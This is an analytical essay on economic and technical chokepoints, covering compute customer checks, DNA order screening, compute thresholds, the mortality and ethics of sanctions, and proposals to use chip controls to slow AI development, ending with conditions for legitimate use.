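Location checks don't reveal who rents a chip, but cloud companies could find out. *Governance Targets*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes the usual proposal. Cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone who wants a large amount of compute, keep records and report suspicious patterns, as banks do. They could watch general features of the work, such as its size, without reading a customer's data. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented chips. It passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the three chip bills now in the defence package do not include it.

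Cloud companies can't tell from an identity check what a customer intends, and if penalties are high, they will probably over-comply, as banks do. A university group in a small country that spends $500 a month would be an obvious customer to turn away.

A threshold reduces this problem, because nearly all customers use far too little compute to matter. The rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres already uses one.

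Cloud providers' checks on their customers resist capture fairly well as long as several companies carry them out, because a customer's influence at one provider doesn't help it at another. But if all the providers bought their checks from a single identity service, an error there would shut a customer out of every cloud at once. Some providers also develop AI themselves and could learn from the checks what their competitors are planning.

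### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies instead of making their own. Many of these companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who is buying. They do this to keep someone who wants to build a biological weapon from buying the parts. A consortium of companies that have agreed to screen says its members make up about 80% of the market.

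The companies in this case adopted screening largely on their own, and the law still does little to require it. A 2024 US framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Careful screening delays some orders and adds staff costs that competitors who don't screen avoid.

Vaccine developers also need dangerous sequences, so a match with one does not prove bad intent. The screening software can only flag the order. Someone who knows biology then has to review it, question the customer and judge the answers. Automating this step would make screening cheaper but much less useful.

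Screening software can also stop tracking the danger it is meant to detect. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that several widely used tools failed to flag many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They told the toolmakers before publishing, and the toolmakers mostly fixed the problem within months. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

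The tools all looked for similarity to known threats, so an order that one tool missed was likely to get past the others too. Having several companies screen orders therefore gave less protection than it seemed to.

### One AI project instead of many

The most drastic proposal is to merge the leading AI developers into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others want an international laboratory, often one like the physics centre CERN. Supporters of a single project hope it would end the race between companies to release models before testing them properly. It would also bring scarce safety researchers together and leave only one set of secrets to guard.

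Even with a single project, the government would need a threshold to define which models only the project may train, and that threshold would become less effective for the same reasons that compute thresholds already do. If good models became cheap enough to train, the government would have to police ever smaller developers or accept that the project was no longer the only one.

If all the important models came from one training run in a merged project, a hidden flaw in that run would reach every user. A spy would need to get into only one organisation, though that organisation could afford better security than a start-up. But a merged project could still try several methods. The Manhattan Project pursued a plutonium bomb and several ways of enriching uranium at the same time, because nobody knew which would work.

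The most serious objection is the risk of capture. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 against a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. An international project would give more governments a say, making it harder for any one of them to capture it. But if every member had to agree to stop a dangerous model, one government or company could block the decision.

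A merger would also end some informal checks that competition provides. Companies test one another's models and publicise their faults, and employees who think their employer is reckless can take their skills to a rival. OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive in 2023 largely because they could move to another company. Staff can use this leverage for good or bad causes, but they would mostly lose it if there were only one project.

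### Making the rules easier to correct

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable way to pick out models that deserve closer examination, though it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Officials can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and check it afterwards. Without a simple threshold, they would have to judge each model individually, which takes longer and gives lobbyists more to argue about.

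Scott thought some legibility was beneficial. One of his examples is the US Centers for Disease Control, where standard reports from hospitals helped doctors recognise new diseases such as AIDS.

The harm from an outdated threshold depends on how the rules treat models on either side of it. If models above the threshold only face more testing, the developer of a harmless one loses some time. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can apply the stricter rules to a risky model below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue for an exemption. Officials need enough expertise to decide on these exceptions.

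Legislators can also let officials move a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years that takes account of more efficient algorithms and chips, but it would only let officials raise the threshold. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so a dangerous ability will eventually fall below even a fixed threshold. It will usually still be dangerous then, and Congress would have to pass a new law to bring it back under the rule. Raising the threshold makes sense only if society has learned to cope with the older abilities, which may often be true but is not guaranteed.

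Companies can also design products to fall just under a regulatory limit, as NVIDIA did with its chips for China. One remedy is to refuse borderline products automatically. Esposito and Sergi report that the version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee approved in January 2026 would do this for new chips close to the performance limits.

Governments can also keep several rules or checks in place at once. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would survive. Developers would then face several sets of requirements, and a mistake in the federal law would not automatically be repeated in every state. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends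 on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and a fair comparison would also need to include the cost of a serious mistake in the only rulebook.

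## Who may use a chokepoint, and at whose cost

When a controller closes a chokepoint, much of the harm can fall on third parties. Patients may go without medicine because a cautious bank blocks a payment, and laboratories may lose helium because of a war they have no part in. Researchers have studied such harm most closely in the case of economic sanctions.

### How many people sanctions kill

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) gives a widely discussed estimate of how sanctions affect death rates. It follows 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and compares each country's death rates under sanctions with its own rates at other times, after allowing for trends that affected every country. It also adjusts for income, girls' schooling, democracy, war and a few other differences.

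Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that sanctions imposed by the United States or the EU without the UN killed about 564,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000), more than five times the number who died in battle. About half of all the deaths they attribute to sanctions since 1970 were of children under five. Death rates under sanctions were about 9% higher for children under five and about 2% higher for people aged 60 to 80.

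The main doubt is whether sanctions cause deaths, because governments tend to sanction countries that are already sliding into dictatorship, conflict or economic collapse, where more people might have died anyway. To try to address this, Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also found no unusual rise in deaths in the three years before sanctions began. Infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and over 10% higher from the seventh year.

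One of their tests uses votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and the EU are less likely to sanction countries that vote as they do, and the votes themselves presumably don't affect death rates at home. If death rates are higher in countries whose votes make sanctions more likely, sanctions are a plausible cause. The researchers found higher death rates among babies for every type of sanction they tested, but among older people only for economic sanctions. The test could still mislead if governments that oppose the West at the UN also run their economies or hospitals worse. The results mostly held when the researchers adjusted for trade and economic policy.

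The estimated deaths from sanctions are only 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. If death rates there were 2% higher for reasons the researchers missed, those reasons would account for more than half of the estimate. The confidence interval does not cover that kind of error. The estimate could also be too low, because sanctions kill partly by making people poorer, and adjusting for income may hide some of those deaths.

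Other studies disagree about whose sanctions do the most harm. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021), in *Sanctioned to Death?*, found that UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5. Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect of UN sanctions, though they could not rule out a large one. In Iran, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries, there was no clear break in life expectancy when sanctions changed. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, thinks the harm may have been hidden or delayed, and notes that Iranians repeatedly had trouble getting and affording medicines.

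Studies of single countries depend heavily on guesses about what would have happened without sanctions. *Revisiting the evidence*, published by the Brookings Institution, criticised an earlier estimate of the harm to Venezuela, co-written by Weisbrot, for lacking a proper comparison with that scenario. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, made a similar complaint about a study that reached the opposite conclusion. By his calculation, that study implies that Venezuela's economy would have shrunk by 98% without sanctions. He has a stake in the subject as director of the non-profit Oil for Venezuela and an expert witness in lawsuits involving the country.

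*The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review sponsored by the World Health Organization, found serious weaknesses in almost all of the 31 studies that estimated an effect. It set aside four because they relied on surveys later implicated in fraud. Sanctioned governments have reason to exaggerate the suffering. Twenty-one of the other 27 studies consistently found harm, and the better studies were about as likely to find it as the weaker ones.

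Sanctions very probably kill people, and broad sanctions that last for years may kill a great many, but the estimate of half a million deaths a year could be far off. It is also weak evidence about the effects of narrower measures. Nobody has shown that restricting AI chips has caused deaths on anything like this scale.

### When the harm is the method

Many people think it is worse to kill bystanders deliberately than to cause their deaths as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect is a stricter philosophical version of this idea. It permits an act that will foreseeably cause harm if the act is not wrong in itself, the person acting does not want the harm, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good result is important enough to justify the harm.

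In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, the philosopher Joy Gordon argues that sanctions fail the test of just war doctrine because they work by harming civilians. An air force that bombs a munitions factory may expect to kill people who live nearby, but the raid would work just as well if they were all away. An army besieging a town needs the people inside to suffer, because their suffering makes the town surrender. Gordon thinks sanctions work like a siege. The Prindle Institute (2022) compares sanctions with President Truman's use of atomic bombs, which relied on killing Japanese civilians to end the war.

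This argument applies to only some uses of a chokepoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* separates economic pressure, which hurts a country until its government gives in, from direct denial, which keeps the country from getting a particular thing. An arms embargo, for example, would work even if it harmed no civilians. American chip controls are also mostly direct denial, so the harm to a Chinese hospital that can't get a fast chip is a side effect. Banking sanctions on Russia do both, making weapon parts harder to pay for and life more expensive for ordinary Russians.

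A defender of economic pressure can reply that a government trying to cause a recession abroad doesn't need anyone to die, and that adults who support an unjust war perhaps have no strong complaint about being poorer for a while. But this reply does not cover young children, who make up about half of the estimated deaths. It is also hard to cause hardship in a poor country without causing deaths. As Gordon points out, losing $1,000 is an annoyance for a well-off family but can mean a winter without heating for a poor one.

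Governments try to keep sanctions from harming civilians by exempting food and medicine. Think Global Health quotes a Syrian health official whose ministry found a supplier and signed a contract for a dialysis machine for a children's hospital in Damascus, then tried for two months to pay and could not. No government needed children to go without treatment, so the doctrine of double effect might excuse the first such case. But officials now know that banks over-comply, blocking even payments the rules allow. If governments keep relying on an exemption that often fails, they are choosing to accept the harm.

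*More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to Gordon, argues that such outcomes result from poor design and that sanctions are not wrong in themselves. That seems right for direct denial, where better design can remove most of the harm without weakening the measure. The argument is less convincing for economic pressure, because a design that harmed nobody would also remove the pressure.

Even where the harm is only a side effect, it has to be proportionate to the expected benefit. Suppose sanctions would kill 20,000 people and have a one-in-three chance of preventing a war that would kill 100,000. On average they would prevent about 33,000 deaths, more than they cause. If the chance of success were only one in ten, they would prevent 10,000 deaths on average and cause 20,000. Gordon cites a study that found sanctions contributed to success about a third of the time, though critics thought even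 that estimate too optimistic.

This is why the difference between hurting a target and having leverage over it matters morally. Sanctions that miss the people who could change a policy may cause a lot of suffering with almost no chance of success. The balance also tends to get worse over time, because deaths seem to rise as sanctions continue while the target finds ways around them, so sanctions that were proportionate at first may become disproportionate.

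### Who has the right to refuse

Refusing to trade is usually not wrong, because nobody has a general right to buy from a particular seller. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sanctions are legally orders from a government to its own citizens. On this view, a government that bars its companies from selling something abroad takes nothing that belongs to foreigners.

Anyone who refuses to sell at a chokepoint should have to give better reasons than an ordinary seller, because the buyer has nowhere else to go, which is also what gives the chokepoint its power. A refusal does little harm to a buyer who can go elsewhere, but it can ruin one who can't. American rules also reach beyond the government's own citizens when they restrict what a Dutch company may sell to China.

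An elected government acting at home usually has the best claim to use a chokepoint. Most of the people bound by its rules can vote, and they can go to court, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon blacklisted it. But this claim depends on the government using its legal powers. When 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies about sexual deepfakes, they asked for something no law required. The companies may well have been right to agree, but a site that lost its account would have had no government decision to challenge.

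People abroad have no such protection. The United States has kept sanctions on Cuba since 1962, though the UN General Assembly has repeatedly called on it to lift them. Infant mortality in Cuba has more than doubled, from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births, according to *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026). The rise alone doesn't show how much of it is due to sanctions, but whatever the share, Cubans can't vote against them. A government can sometimes answer that it is protecting others who have no vote either, such as Ukrainians under Russian attack. That defense is much stronger when the aim is to stop an invasion than when it is to win a trade concession.

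Farrell writes in Programmable Mutter that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good, and sometimes had trouble seeing that others might doubt its right to do so. Sharing the decision with other countries could help. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that UN sanctions might do less harm because the UN debates them in public and the target country can take part. But Gutmann and colleagues found that UN sanctions do more harm, so the evidence doesn't show that sharing the decision saves lives, though it is fairer to let the people affected be heard.

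Private firms normally choose their customers without giving them a hearing. This does little harm when the customer can go elsewhere, but the card networks can force a lawful business to close by cutting it off, and they don't have to give reasons or hear an appeal. Legislators could require the few firms with this power to do both. A network would still need to be able to cut off a suspected fraudster at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

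Workers who refuse to work withhold only their own labour and usually lose wages. This makes their refusal easier to justify and discourages them from refusing over small matters. The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 risked less than most strikers, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Campaigners such as Collective Shout, which complained about violent sex games, withheld nothing themselves. They asked payment companies to act, as anyone may, but the companies were responsible for deciding whether the complaint justified removing other people's work.

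Gordon thinks the sanctions on South Africa were different because many of the Black South Africans who suffered most from them had supported them. The consent of the people it will harm is probably the best justification for using a chokepoint. Such consent is rare, and as Gordon says, a boxer's consent to being hit doesn't justify hitting anyone else.

### The dispute over using compute to slow AI

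Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity want to use the chip supply chain to slow its development. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses this in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues that safety research takes time, and that people could lose control of the AI they build if competition leaves too little time between generations. He therefore wants governments to be able to slow development if necessary.

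Carlsmith thinks rival countries might agree to slow down, though many people assume that each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country races and wins, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither races. If the rival is racing, your country should probably race too. If the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which is hardly worth it. Each country would then be willing to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Control over chips could help build that trust, because each side could check that the other was not building up a huge amount of compute.

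Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use its hold over the chip supply chain to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world.

The leverage would shrink as algorithms improved. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the compute of a leader that had paused would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. A pause might slow this progress, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed it up, and if they doubled the pace, the project with a tenth of the compute would catch up in just over a year.

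In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David SJ objects that such a regime could itself cause a catastrophe. Whoever ran it would need severe powers to control a resource that the whole economy depends on, and could use those powers to make themselves impossible to remove. David SJ thinks a permanent dictatorship might be worse than extinction, and that this danger is probably greater than the one the regime would prevent.

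David SJ, who advised the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often make between AI chips and uranium, which governments already control. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything, so inspectors would have to look at what people do with them. David SJ spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. David SJ does still support some export controls and identity checks on chip customers.

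The best reply to David SJ is that leaving AI alone may concentrate power too. The company or country that wins an unrestrained race might end up with more power than any chip regulator, and with less oversight. The privacy objection is much weaker against monitoring very large clusters than against monitoring every chip, because only a few companies own enough chips to train a leading model, and officials could inspect those companies without monitoring anyone else.

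But as algorithms improved, such a regime would need to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually researchers' ideas as well as their chips. Carlsmith himself finds the surveillance this would require extremely scary. This surveillance is the most serious problem with his proposal, and a much stronger objection to a pause of several decades than to one of a few years.

Carlsmith shares the worry about power, mainly for international regimes. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI models without owning any, as aviation officials approve planes without building them. Rival countries would struggle to find an inspector they both trust. An American company would have to show the inspector its most valuable secrets, and it would assume that anyone connected with China would pass them on. Countries might then merge their projects or let the strongest country enforce the rules,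 and either choice would concentrate a great deal of power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and letting their powers expire.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely each disaster is, which nobody can measure well. Someone who thinks unrestrained AI has a 1% chance of ending in extinction has little reason to accept a new global authority over chips, while someone who thinks the chance is 30% may accept one with serious flaws. A short regime that covers only the largest clusters would best answer both sets of objections, but its supporters would still have to show that it could end. One way is to have it lapse unless several countries agree to renew it, though a single country could then end it too early.

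### Secrecy, and accepting the same from a rival

A simple test of any use of a chokepoint is whether whoever uses it would accept the same from a rival. The United States did badly on this test in October 2025, when it condemned China's rule on goods made abroad as coercion, although that rule borrowed from American ones. An American official could answer that keeping advanced chips from a foreign army is different from punishing a trading partner. That may be true, but Chinese officials also say they are protecting their security, and each government tends to believe its own justification.

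The test of whether a country would accept the same conduct from a rival works better on how a government acts than on its reasons. A country can reasonably ask whether it would accept a rival's rule that came with no explanation, hearing or end date. If not, it should avoid writing such rules, because a rival may copy them whatever it thinks of the motive, and that would worsen the security dilemma.

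Secrecy makes these judgements harder. The Dutch and American governments never published their January 2023 deal on chipmaking machines, so Dutch voters couldn't judge it. Pinna Pintor and colleagues report that governments often reveal little about why and when they impose sanctions, which makes it harder for researchers to measure the damage. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond national resilience* that no global system monitors how sanctions affect health and rights.

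Some secrecy is justified before a measure takes effect, because a warning gives the target time to stock up, as Chinese factories did with ASML's machines in 2023. The case for secrecy is much weaker once the measure is in force, since the target already knows about it.

### Conditions that supporters and critics share

Supporters and critics of this kind of power, including Gordon, Fishman and Carlsmith, disagree about when to use it, but some conditions keep recurring in their arguments:

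1. **A stated aim.** The controller says publicly what it wants, precisely enough for others to tell whether it has got it.
2. **A way to end the pressure.** The target can do something that will restore its access.
3. **Appeal.** The people affected can challenge the decision before someone other than the controller.
4. **A limit in time.** The measure expires unless somebody reviews its effects and renews it.
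5. **Shared control.** More than one independent party has to agree to the measure.

The second condition is practical as well as fair. A target that complies and remains cut off has given up what was demanded and must still rely on its alternatives, so it would have done better to refuse. Gordon's account of Iraq illustrates the problem. The UN first imposed sanctions because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Iraq withdrew in 1991, but the sanctions continued for years, with new demands about weapons. Some of the policy makers involved also wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power, a demand he could hardly be expected to meet.

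The conditions also have drawbacks. A target may try to wait out a measure that expires, an appeal gives smugglers time to move goods, and partners may refuse to agree in an emergency. A government that can't wait could act first and meet the conditions within a few months.

The American controls on AI chips for China meet few of the conditions. They have a published military aim, though the government's share of the revenue from some sales makes that aim less clear. The United States has not said what China could do to have the controls lifted, so China has no way to end them. A defender can fairly answer that the controls are meant to deny China the chips directly, so there is nothing for China to comply with, but this also means they give China no reason to change its behaviour.

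Companies can apply for licences from the department that wrote the rules, but this is a weak form of appeal. The controls have no general expiry date. The Dutch government shared some control of the rules for ASML's machines, but only under pressure.

The controls do better on harm to bystanders, which seems to consist mostly of higher costs for Chinese companies and researchers. Their failure to meet the conditions is therefore less serious than it would be for sanctions that keep a hospital from buying a dialysis machine. Congress could still add the missing time limit fairly easily, by having each chip rule expire after a few years unless officials publish evidence that it is working and report whom it has hurt.
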